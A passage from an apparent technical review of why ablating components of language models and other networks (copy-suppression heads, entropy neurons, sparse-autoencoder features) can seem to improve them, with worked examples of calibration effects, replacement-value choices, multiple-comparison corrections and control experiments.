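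It is less clear why such an overshoot would raise the loss in GPT-Neo. Repeating the earlier token is always correct in the second half of the sequence, so a stronger push towards that token should help. The excess would have to raise the loss indirectly, for instance by disturbing later layers. Repeated random tokens are also very unlike ordinary text, so training would have done little to correct the problem.

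## Components that hold back the model's answer

Some components lower the score of the answer that the rest of the network favours, and others make every prediction less certain. This reduces the loss on average, because the favoured answer is often wrong. But removing these components helps on a test where the favoured answer is usually right. Neither of Mishra's explanations covers this case, because such a component need not serve another domain or duplicate another component's signal.

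### Heads that suppress copied words

GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has two clear examples. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes the sentence about Mary and John. Three heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two heads in the last two layers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called these two heads "negative heads" and guessed that they help the model "hedge", which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

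They isolated 26 heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task, fixed the others at their average outputs, and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The difference was 3.10. It rose to 3.13 or 3.27 when they removed one negative head, depending on which, and to 4.07 when they removed both. Each head apparently compensates when the other is missing, a form of self-repair. The full model already preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences, so removing the negative heads could hardly have raised its accuracy.

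*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the earlier of the two heads does on ordinary text. When the layers before it predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. Without the head, GPT-2 small continues "All's fair in love and" with "love", an example from the researchers' summary, *All's Fair in Love and Love*. In the sentence about Mary and John, the copied word is the right one, so the head lowers the logit of the correct answer.

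The evidence for this account is strong. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

Removing the head raises the average loss on web text similar to GPT-2's training data. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the rise. It is at most about 0.01 in a plot, on a loss of about 3.03, but more than 0.05 in an appendix. Although the head helps on average, it worsens the model's predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them. Two other heads worsen predictions on most tokens but still reduce the average loss.

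Removing other heads can also reverse a negative head's effect. After Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that raise the score of "Mary", one of the negative heads began to support the right name. Something similar may have happened in GPT-Neo, where three heads went from harmful to useful after a fourth was removed.

#### Why these heads form

One of several theories from McDougall and colleagues is that negative heads could counteract GPT-2's tendency to repeat the current word. The model has this tendency because it uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and to turn its final vector into predictions. In a related test, the researchers subtracted the current word's original vector from the residual stream after the first layer, and the loss on 3,000 web documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044.

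This is a rare case where removal helps on text like the training data. The slope argument does not rule it out, because the matrix has other uses and training could not adjust a weight that scaled only this contribution. However, the theory cannot fully explain negative heads, because Pythia models use two separate matrices and still have them, though they are weaker.

Another theory is that models first learn to copy words too readily and later learn to restrain the copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in Pythia. After 2,000 training steps, the version with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of sentences, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Some heads copied the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the right name's lead by 0.80.

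At that stage, the head that would later suppress the repeated name most gave it less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of this head into early checkpoints of three Pythia models. This change alone produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement expected from the rest of training. Suppression helps here because the copied name is wrong, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right name.

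Replacing the early model's internal activity at the second "John" with a random vector raised the right name's average lead from −0.75 to 0.17, even though a random vector contains no information about the answer. The same replacement in the fully trained model reduced the lead from 3.79 to −0.34.

#### Suppression in newer models

Recent work has found heads with related effects in larger models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines heads in Gemma 3 that suppress the original answer when a question is negated. In the four-billion-parameter version, the researchers replaced five heads' outputs with those from the question without the negation. This shifted the model back towards the original answer by 29.5% on a normalised measure, compared with 12.0% for random heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a model lists several correct answers,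 attention in the final layers lowers the logits of those it has already given. In both cases the context rules out the suppressed answer, so removing the heads should mostly harm the model's performance.

Copy suppression does not always make a model less confident. In the small transformers studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copy-suppressing head slightly raised confidence. It worked in parallel with the copying heads, so it could not respond to their predictions.

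### Neurons that regulate confidence

A model's entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer that raise entropy while hardly changing which answer comes first. These entropy neurons write into directions of the residual stream that the output matrix maps to almost zero. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector but adds very little to any logit, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits together.

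Suppose the leading answer is 4 logits ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. If an entropy neuron shrinks the logits by a fifth, the lead falls to 3.2 and the probability to 96.1%. This raises the loss by 0.02 when the leading answer is right and lowers it by 0.78 when that answer is wrong. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 3% of such cases.

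Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B. When they held the strongest entropy neuron down to its average activity, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose where it was confidently wrong. Their main comparison across neurons averaged the absolute change in loss, so those figures do not show whether the loss rose overall. The effect was greatest on repeated text, where copying the earlier passage is always correct. There, holding down one neuron in GPT-2 small cut entropy by up to 70%.

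Later studies confirm the effect on entropy. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy proportionally far more than loss. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that removing 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy on a question-answering dataset, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. The share of these neurons' effect that comes from normalisation varies by model. Stolfo and colleagues put it at about 80% in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

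Removing entropy neurons can occasionally change the answer, because their effect is not purely a rescaling. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and then asked them to complete "Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activity of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, with averages. Of the answers that had been neither the word from the false statement nor the learned fact, 2.5% switched to the word from the false statement, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. Of the answers that had matched the learned fact, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

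These effects are small, but they show that whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the scoring. Each switch from the learned fact to the copied word would count as an improvement on a test of whether a model follows the text it is given, but as an error on a test of factual knowledge.

### Higher scores without more information

Removing such a component can raise accuracy and worsen the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a model always chooses between a copied word and one alternative. Its earlier layers put the copied word 3 logits ahead, giving it a probability of 95%. A suppressing head subtracts 3.2 logits, which lowers the probability to 45%. The table shows the results with and without the head, depending on how often the copied word is right.

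| Copied word is right | 45% | 60% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the head | 55% | 40% | 1% |
| Accuracy without it | 45% | 60% | 99% |
| Log loss with the head | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Log loss without it | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.08 |

If the copied word is right 45% of the time in the training data, the intact model is perfectly calibrated there, and removing the head worsens both accuracy and log loss. If the copied word is right 60% of the time, removal raises accuracy by 20 points but makes the log loss much worse, because the model now assigns 95% probability to an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Removal improves accuracy when the copied word is right more than half the time, but it improves log loss only when that rate is above about 77%.

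The model's forecast doesn't vary between questions, either with the head or without it, so none of these gains comes from better information about the answer. Where LASER raised both accuracy and loss, the gains in accuracy could have arisen in the same way.

Forecasts can improve in a similar way. Suppose four sample paths predict 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and removing a component pulls them halfway towards their average, to 9.5, 10.5, 11.5 and 12.5. If the temperature turns out to be 11, CRPS falls from 0.75 to 0.375. If it turns out to be 15, CRPS rises from 2.75 to 3.375. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the narrower forecast scores better on average when 11 degrees occurs more than 62.5% of the time. The average prediction is 11 degrees with or without the component, so a lower CRPS does not by itself show that the model predicts the temperature better.

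### Calibration and discrimination

Splitting the score into parts separates gains in confidence from gains in information. Take all the cases in which a model gave the same forecast *p*, a list of probabilities for the possible answers, and let *q* be how often each answer was actually right in that group. The average log loss is then

log loss = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination.

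- Calibration error is the average of Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*) over all cases. It is zero if the forecasts match the actual frequencies.
- Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the overall frequencies. It depends on the test data and not on the model.
- Discrimination is how much lower the loss would be if each group received its own frequencies *q* as the forecast.

In the example, discrimination is zero throughout. When the copied word is right 60% of the time, uncertainty is 0.67, and removing the head increases the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.58. When the word is right 99% of the time, uncertainty is 0.06, and removing the head reduces the calibration error from 0.74 to 0.02. CRPS splits into the same three parts because, under CRPS too, the best forecast for a group is the group's actual distribution of outcomes.

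An ablation cannot change discrimination if it replaces each distinct forecast value with a new one and no two values become the same. However, an entropy neuron that is more active when the model is likely to be wrong carries information about the model's errors, so removing it can reduce discrimination as well as calibration.

Accuracy does not split this way, because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. As in the example, a change in calibration alone can raise accuracy by 20 points.

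Grouping identical forecasts is impractical for a language model because it almost never gives the same forecast twice. A rougher check uses the entropy calibration error, which *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines as the difference between a model's entropy and its log loss. A calibrated model has a difference of zero, and an overconfident one has a log loss above its entropy. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a model with a difference of zero may still be miscalibrated.

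### A difference of domain or of metric

Training on log loss should set the strength of a suppressing component to suit the training data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that, for this reason, models trained only to predict text should be well calibrated on a large class of questions. If removing a suppressing component from such a model lowers the log loss on new data, this is probably because the favoured answer is right more often there than in training. The improvement then comes from a difference between the training and target domains, as in the 99% column. This differs from Mishra's version of domain adaptation because the component is useful across the training domains, wherever the model would otherwise be too confident.

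If removing a component raises accuracy but worsens the log loss, the apparent improvement may come only from the choice of metric. This can happen even on the training data. Suppose the copied word is 3 logits ahead in half the cases, where it is right 60% of the time, and 6 logits ahead in the other half, where it is right 55% of the time. If a head has to subtract the same amount in every case, subtracting 4 gives the lowest log loss. The copied word then has a probability of 27% in the first half, even though it is usually right there, and 88% in the second. Removing the head raises accuracy from 47.5% to 57.5% but doubles the log loss from 0.97 to 1.98. Training had already found the head strength that minimises the log loss, but accuracy is higher at a different strength.

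Training after pretraining (post-training) complicates this distinction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimises a different objective. Yet *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. Neurons that suited the original training loss may therefore hold back the finished model's answer too much or too little, and removing them could then improve even the log loss on familiar kinds of text.

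## Measurement errors that look like improvements

Sometimes removing a component only appears to improve a network. The researcher may have compared the ablated network with the wrong baseline, replaced the component's output with a value that had its own effects, or picked the best of many noisy results.

### Undoing the damage done by an autoencoder

An experiment that removes sparse-autoencoder features involves three versions of the network: the unpatched model, the network with the complete reconstruction inserted, and the network with the reconstruction minus some features. Inserting the reconstruction usually makes predictions worse. Removing features may then undo only part of that harm, so the network is still worse than the unpatched model. This is the most likely explanation of the Chronos figures.

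Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and the unpatched model predicts 21. The autoencoder fails to reproduce activity that lowers the prediction by 5 degrees, so the model predicts 26 when the reconstruction is inserted. Removing a feature that adds 4 degrees lowers the prediction to 22. This cuts the error from 6 degrees to 2, but the unpatched model's error was only 1. The feature looks harmful because the activity that normally offsets it is missing from the reconstruction.

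The remedy is to add the reconstruction error back. If *x* is the original activity, *x̂* the reconstruction and *e* = *x* − *x̂* the error, then removing feature *j*, with strength *zⱼ* and direction *dⱼ*, gives

*x̂* − *zⱼdⱼ* + *e* = *x* − *zⱼdⱼ*.

The reconstruction cancels out, so the edit changes only the chosen feature. In the example, the network now predicts 17 degrees without the feature. Its error is 3 degrees instead of 1, so the feature was useful after all.

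Marks and colleagues kept the error in place this way when they removed gender features. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general edit, *x* + (*τ* − *zⱼ*)*dⱼ*, on two Gemma 3 language models. Setting *τ* to zero removes the feature, and setting it to the feature's mean replaces it with a typical value. The paper compares each edited run with an unedited run on the same prompt.

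Adding the error back can leave the removal incomplete. If the autoencoder underestimates how active a feature is, the rest of the feature stays in *e* and therefore in the network, so the effect of removing it may look too small. The comparison with the unpatched model is still valid, and if a study reports all three scores, readers can see how much of a change came from the autoencoder.

#### How much harm a reconstruction does

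*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, measures this harm by how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. The loss consistently rose more for the residual stream, which Mishra replaced in Chronos, than for the output of a single attention or MLP unit.

Many studies report the harm only as a fraction. With *L* for the unpatched model's loss, *L*ᵣ for the loss with the reconstruction and *L*₀ for the loss with the activity set to zero, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines

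loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. But the baseline for the score is zeroing the whole residual stream, which does enormous damage, so a reconstruction can score close to 1 and still do enough harm to affect an ablation experiment.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between about 0.98 and 0.995 for autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. If zeroing the stream raises the loss by 10, a score of 0.995 means that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.05, and a score of 0.98 means an increase of 0.2. For comparison, the truncation that nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy on factual questions raised its training loss by about 0.04. The Gemma autoencoders used roughly 800 to 1,400 active features per token. An autoencoder limited to 64, as in Chronos, would normally raise the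 loss more.

Part of the loss can come from a few extremely large activations. Language models produce these on certain tokens, which many attention heads then attend to by default. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder with 64 active features uses nearly all of them to represent the large activations on such a token. The paper proposes removing the single direction along which activity varies most, reconstructing the rest with the autoencoder, and then adding the direction back. This reduced the unexplained variance in the rest of the activity in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%. The method makes the reconstruction error smaller, but eliminating the error's effect requires adding all of it back.

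Inserting an autoencoder can also lower a model's loss. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this in diffusion language models, which start from partly masked text and fill in the gaps over several steps. In early layers, inserting an autoencoder with few active features sometimes lowered the loss on the masked words. The effect was absent or much weaker in ordinary language models. Where this happens, a gain from the reconstruction could be mistaken for an effect of removing a feature, even if the comparison is with the unpatched model. Adding the reconstruction error back prevents this mistake too.

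### Choosing a replacement value

Removing a head or neuron creates a similar problem, the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The value that replaces the component's output can make the network treat the input as a different one. It can also conflict with the information other components carry about the input, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with zero can do either if the output is normally far from zero.

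Optimal ablation looks for the least misleading constant. Let *f*(*x*) be the intact network's output for input *x*, and *f*(*x*; *k*) its output with the component fixed at *k*. The method uses

*k*\* = the *k* that minimises E[loss(*f*(*x*; *k*), *f*(*x*))],

where E is the average over inputs for the task. There is no formula for *k*\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

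Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because zero and the mean are also constants, and the harm from resampling is an average over many constants. All these methods delete everything the component could convey about the input, so any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must come from the replacement value.

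This extra harm usually makes up most of the harm that the standard methods measure. Li and Janson tested the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does not remove the extra harm entirely. If a component always conveys precise information, any constant that replaces it will give the network wrong information to some extent, and a fitted constant may also activate mechanisms that the network does not normally use for the task.

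In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared several simpler replacements, including the neuron's most common value, which they call its peak. The table shows accuracy in percent after they removed a random half of the attention neurons from two language models and an image classifier.

| | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
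| Intact | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Values from random inputs | 18–27 | 16–25 | 39.3 |

Setting neurons to zero works fairly well here because most of these neurons have activity centred on zero. Values from random inputs did far more damage, partly because those inputs were unusual, such as strings of random characters. The best replacement value also varied. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons removed, zero gave an accuracy of 11.2%, the mean 10.5% and the peak 6.4%.

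#### When the sign changes

Whether removing a component seems to help or harm can also depend on the value that replaces its output. Suppose the output on the target data is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, and the readout adds it to a prediction from the rest of the network that is always 3 too low. The output's variation is useless on these data, so the intact network is always off by 2. Replacing the output with its average of 3 eliminates the error, while replacing it with 0 increases the error to 3.

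| Component's output | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Intact (1 or 5) | 4 |
| Zero | 9 |
| Mean on the target data (3) | 0 |
| Mean on other data (say, 6) | 9 |
| Resampled from the target data (1 or 5, at random) | 4 |

The component looks useful under zero ablation, harmful under mean ablation and irrelevant under resampling, although all three delete the same information. The mean also has to come from suitable data, since replacing the component's output with its average over a different domain does as much harm here as replacing it with zero.

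The replacement value itself can also create a gain. If a network answers "no" too often, any constant that pushes it towards "yes" may raise its accuracy, regardless of what the component did. To check for this, a researcher can keep the component's variation and change only its average. For zero ablation, that means subtracting the component's mean from its output on every input. If the subtraction alone produces the gain, the gain did not come from removing the information the component carried.

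Li and Janson search for the best constant by comparing the ablated network's outputs with the intact network's, but the same search can use the true answers. If even the best constant then fails to lower the loss, no other replacement that ignores the input will lower it on average. If the best constant does lower the loss, the result needs more caution, because the constant is a vector of many numbers and fitting it to the target data is a form of training. The constant therefore needs separate test data, as in Li and Janson's experiment on factual recall, where they fitted a constant on 60% of the prompts and evaluated it on the other 40%. An improvement is easier to attribute to the removal if it appears with zero, the mean and resampling alike.

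### Picking the best of many removals

Suppose a researcher removes each of 144 components in turn and tests the network on 1,000 items. None of the components is harmful. Each removal simply turns 2% of all answers from wrong to right and another 2% from right to wrong, at random. The number of correct answers then changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.04) ≈ 6.3 answers, or 0.63 percentage points.

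The highest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the best removal will appear to raise accuracy by about 1.7 points even though none of the removals helps.

The search over CLIP's heads had the same dimensions as the example. The best single-head removal raised mean recall by 1.2 points, which chance could explain if the removals flipped about as many results as in the example. Mean recall is somewhat less noisy than a single accuracy score because it averages three related measures.

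#### Paired tests

The intact and ablated networks answer the same items, so a good test ignores the items on which they agree. If *b* answers change from wrong to right and *c* change from right to wrong, McNemar's test asks how often a fair coin would split *b* + *c* cases as unevenly as this. For large counts, the quantity

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1 if removal has no effect. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the researcher instead treated two accuracies of 70% as coming from unrelated sets of 1,000 items, the standard deviation of their difference would be 2.0 points rather than 0.63.

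Suppose the best of the 144 removals corrects 28 wrong answers and makes 11 right answers wrong, a gain of 1.7 points. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven about 1% of the time. That would be good evidence if the researcher had planned to test only this component. But among 144 removals with no real effect, one or two should produce a split this uneven by chance, as either a gain or a loss.

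Counting only the corrected answers is also misleading. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited selected features in the question and in the answer options, strengthening some and removing others. This corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% when they edited random features, a larger difference than chance would explain. But the edits to selected features corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct ones wrong, so these features influenced the answers more than random ones did, but editing them produced no net improvement.

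#### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 components, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least as large no more than 0.035% of the time. In the example, this requires a gain of about 2.3 points.

A researcher who wants a list of harmful components and can tolerate a few mistakes in it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the results by p-value, from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if removal has no effect. The procedure then finds the last result whose p-value is at most 5% × (its rank)/144, and accepts that result and all those before it. If the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way, the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results is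 at most 5%.

Such corrections are standard in brain imaging, partly because of an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activity correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

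The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the effect. A researcher can do something similar for ablation by tossing a coin for each item. On heads, the researcher swaps the intact and ablated networks' results for that item, using the same toss for all 144 components. This cancels any systematic benefit but keeps the noise and any correlation between components. Repeating this many times and recording the best gain each time shows how large a best gain to expect by chance. Even 20 repetitions can be enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 4.8%.

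#### Confirmation on fresh data

Corrections are harder to apply when the search covers combinations of components. There are 487,344 ways to choose three components from 144. For the smallest version of CLIP, Lin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that kept 48 candidate lists of heads and ran for up to 100 generations. It could therefore evaluate about 4,800 lists, with later lists depending on the results of earlier ones.

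It is easier to choose the component first and then test its removal once on new items. In the example with 144 useless components, the apparent gain of 1.7 points would fall to zero on average. The new test makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction, but it does need enough items. If removal flips 4% of the answers and the true gain is one point, about 3,100 new items give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level.

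Claims about an individual feature need another kind of confirmation, because a second autoencoder may not contain that feature. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders of one type on different amounts of activity from Gemma-2-2B and compared their features. Only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in an autoencoder trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. The autoencoders performed similarly on many other measures. When removing a feature appears to help, training a second autoencoder and removing the closest equivalent is therefore a useful check.

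### Scoring forecasts from a few sample paths

Probabilistic forecasts add another source of error, because the score depends on random draws. CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. With *m* sample paths, a common estimate of that distance is the average over all *m*² ordered pairs, including each path paired with itself. The distance between a path and itself is zero, so including these pairs makes the estimate too small. This raises the CRPS by *G*/(2*m*) on average, where *G* is the true average distance between two independent draws.

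For the four paths of 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees and a true temperature of 10, this method gives the CRPS of 0.75 calculated earlier. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias and gives 0.33. The bias is *G*/8 with four paths and *G*/16 with eight, so scores from runs with different numbers of paths are not directly comparable.

The bias also favors narrower forecasts. If removing a component halves *G* from 8 to 4 and leaves the true CRPS unchanged, the estimated CRPS with four paths still falls by 0.5, so the removal looks like an improvement.

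Random noise remains even without this bias. A researcher can measure it by scoring the unpatched model twice with different random draws. If the difference between the two scores for a single window has a standard deviation of 8, the difference between the averages over 256 independent windows will have a standard deviation of 0.5.

Using the same random numbers for the intact and ablated networks can reduce the noise further. This works less well for a model like Chronos, which feeds each sampled token back into the network, because the two forecasts can diverge once one token differs. Windows that overlap or come from the same stretch of a series are not independent, so the effective number of windows may be much smaller than the number tested.

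### Which gains held up on new data

Several of the larger gains also appeared in tests on separate data. The table lists the main cases in which researchers chose components, or the number of components, by their effect on a score.

| Study and task | Data used for the choice | Result on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, arithmetic in SmolLM3 | 2,000 questions | +13.1 points |
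| Sharma and colleagues, facts in GPT-J | 20% of the dataset | +10.8 points |
| Ali and colleagues, BoolQ in Llama 2 7B | 10 examples | +7.6 points |
| Lin and colleagues, several heads in Chinese CLIP | 1,000 images | +1.5 points (+2.6 on the images used for the choice) |
| Viespoli and Nanni, layers of image classifiers | Validation images | +1.0 points for one network, −0.1 to −0.3 for three others |
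| Lin and colleagues, best single head | 1,000 images | None reported (+1.2 on the images used for the choice) |
| Punglia and colleagues, best of 37 language interventions | The test problems | None reported |
| Anani and colleagues, size of image circuits | The test images | None reported |

With the heads that Lin and colleagues chose on MS COCO, the smallest English CLIP's mean recall on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, rose from 83.0 to 84.9 in searches for images but hardly changed in searches for captions (94.3 to 94.4).

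Two other gains, one from deleting Sentence-T5's degrading dimensions and one in Mishra's smaller Chronos run, remain unconfirmed. Mishra did not select features by their effect on the forecasts, so selection is not the main concern in that run.

The evidence for deleting whole layers is less clear. Naim and colleagues' results on other data splits help confirm the gains. The similar gains they found with different random seeds are weaker evidence, because repeated searches on the same questions share the same selection bias. Even a separate test set would not rule out answer format as the cause of the 20-point gain in mathematics, because its questions would have the same format and length limit.

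## Experiments that separate the explanations

A gain over the unpatched model that persists on new data could still have any of several causes. Seven tests help identify the right one. Implicit domain adaptation and redundancy would produce some of the same results, so no single test is enough, but a combination usually is.

Two toy models from earlier show what to expect. In the domain example, a feature's best weight is 1.2 in two domains and 0 in the third, which is the target. Training gives the feature a weight of 0.8, and removing it lowers the target error by 0.64. In the copies example, four components carry the same signal with independent noise, and the readout gives each a weight of 0.2. The noise variance is 1 in training and 4 on the target data, and removing one copy lowers the target error by 0.04.

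### Testing every training domain

A researcher can ablate the same components on each training domain as well as on the target. In the domain example, the error rises by 1.28 in each of the other two domains. In the copies example, it rises by 0.08 on the training data, and by the same amount in every domain if all are equally noisy. The researcher should therefore compare how the harm is distributed across the training domains, because ablation can harm performance on the training data under either explanation.

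Even the distribution of the effect across domains can be misleading. Suppose the copies model trains on four domains of equal size, three without noise and one with a noise variance of 4. The average noise is still 1, so the readout learns the same weight as before. Removing a copy changes the error in a domain with noise *u* by 0.04 × (3 − *u*). The error rises by 0.12 in each clean domain and falls by 0.04 in the noisy one. The copy seems useful only in the three clean domains, although all four use the same signal.

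Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on a large scale, though their aim was to find which neurons each task needs. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem with a different answer, and tested the network on all the other tasks. Across six language models, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Neurons for language tasks were the most specific, with accuracy falling by 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it.

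Large models therefore contain components that serve mainly one domain, as the domain adaptation explanation requires. But removing these components slightly reduced performance in other domains on average. Performance may still have improved in some cases, so a study of improvements should report the result for every pair of domains.

### Random removal of the same size

Removing components can also harm some domains by damaging the network in general. This may be why suppressing about a third of CLIP's heads made searches for pictures of code less accurate. The second test therefore compares the effect of removing the chosen components with the effect of removing random ones.

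If domain adaptation is the cause, removing the chosen components should improve the network, but removing random ones should not. If redundancy is the cause, removing any copy from the same group should help as much as removing the chosen one, while removing components outside the group should not help. If removing random components from anywhere in the network helps just as much, the cause is probably something general, such as a change in confidence.

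The random set must also remove a similar amount of activity. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained a linear classifier on autoencoder features to recognise actions in videos. Zeroing the ten features with the largest classifier weights reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random features left it at 20.4%. The two sets matched only in the number of features. Many features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given input, so the random removals may have changed very little.

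*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a recipe for a closer match. Let *r*(*S*) be the vector that the features in a set *S* add to the residual stream. The researcher adds random features to a control set *R* one at a time until

|‖*r*(*R*)‖ − ‖*r*(*S*)‖| ≤ *τ*‖*r*(*S*)‖,

where *τ* is the tolerance. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature with five random ones of similar strength, taken from the same autoencoder and measured at the same positions in the text.

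Gong and colleagues matched their controls on more properties. They tested whether their method would still find the backup heads if they first removed heads other than the main ones. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, harm to the task and change in output. The method ranked the known backups well when the main heads were removed (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but averaged only 0.40 with the matched sets. A study of improvements can also match controls on depth and change in output, but not on the effect on the score, because that effect is what needs explaining.

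#### A gain that passes the test without better answers

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. They removed the 10% of neurons that contributed most in a domain and tested the models on that domain's tasks. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell to about 1% or less in all six models. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any task. Scores were lower after targeted removal than after random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons.

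Both exceptions involve Qwen1.5 and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Removing one set of medical neurons raised accuracy from 14.6% to 35.4%, and removing another raised it to 46.4%, while random removal left it unchanged. However, the intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. Removing the medical neurons merely changed the model's preferred answer, and afterwards it missed all 55 questions whose correct answer was "maybe".

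#### Removing test classes instead of components

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also compared targeted with random removal in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, but they removed classes from the test data, not components from the network. They trained image classifiers and tested whether pictures from new classes form separate clusters in the networks' features. They scored this with Recall@1, the percentage of pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

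Their theory predicts difficulty when a classifier assigns several new classes to the same training class, for example when it labels two new bird species as the same familiar one. They therefore kept one class at random from each such group and dropped the others. For comparison, they dropped the same number of classes at random.

Targeted removal scored 2.31 points higher than random removal on average and did better in 53 of 64 comparisons. These figures agree with the paper's tables, although an appendix gives 1.73 points and 51 comparisons. The random control looks essential given the tables' scores with no classes removed. Recall@1 averaged about 39% with all classes, 54% after random removal and 57% after targeted removal. Most of the apparent 18-point gain came from having fewer wrong classes among the possible neighbours.

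In the scores with all classes, the columns for product and clothing photographs seem to have been swapped by mistake, since they match the paper's other results only when exchanged. Correcting this does not affect the averages, but random removal then raises the score in every comparison instead of lowering it in eight. The remaining advantage of 2.31 points supports the theory about overlapping classes but is not evidence that surplus components harm a network.

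### Removing components singly, in pairs and in groups

Removing an interchangeable copy should raise the error more when fewer copies remain. In the copies example, removing all four one after another raises the training error by 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32. The error on the target data changes by −0.04, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. On both datasets, each change is 0.08 higher than the one before.

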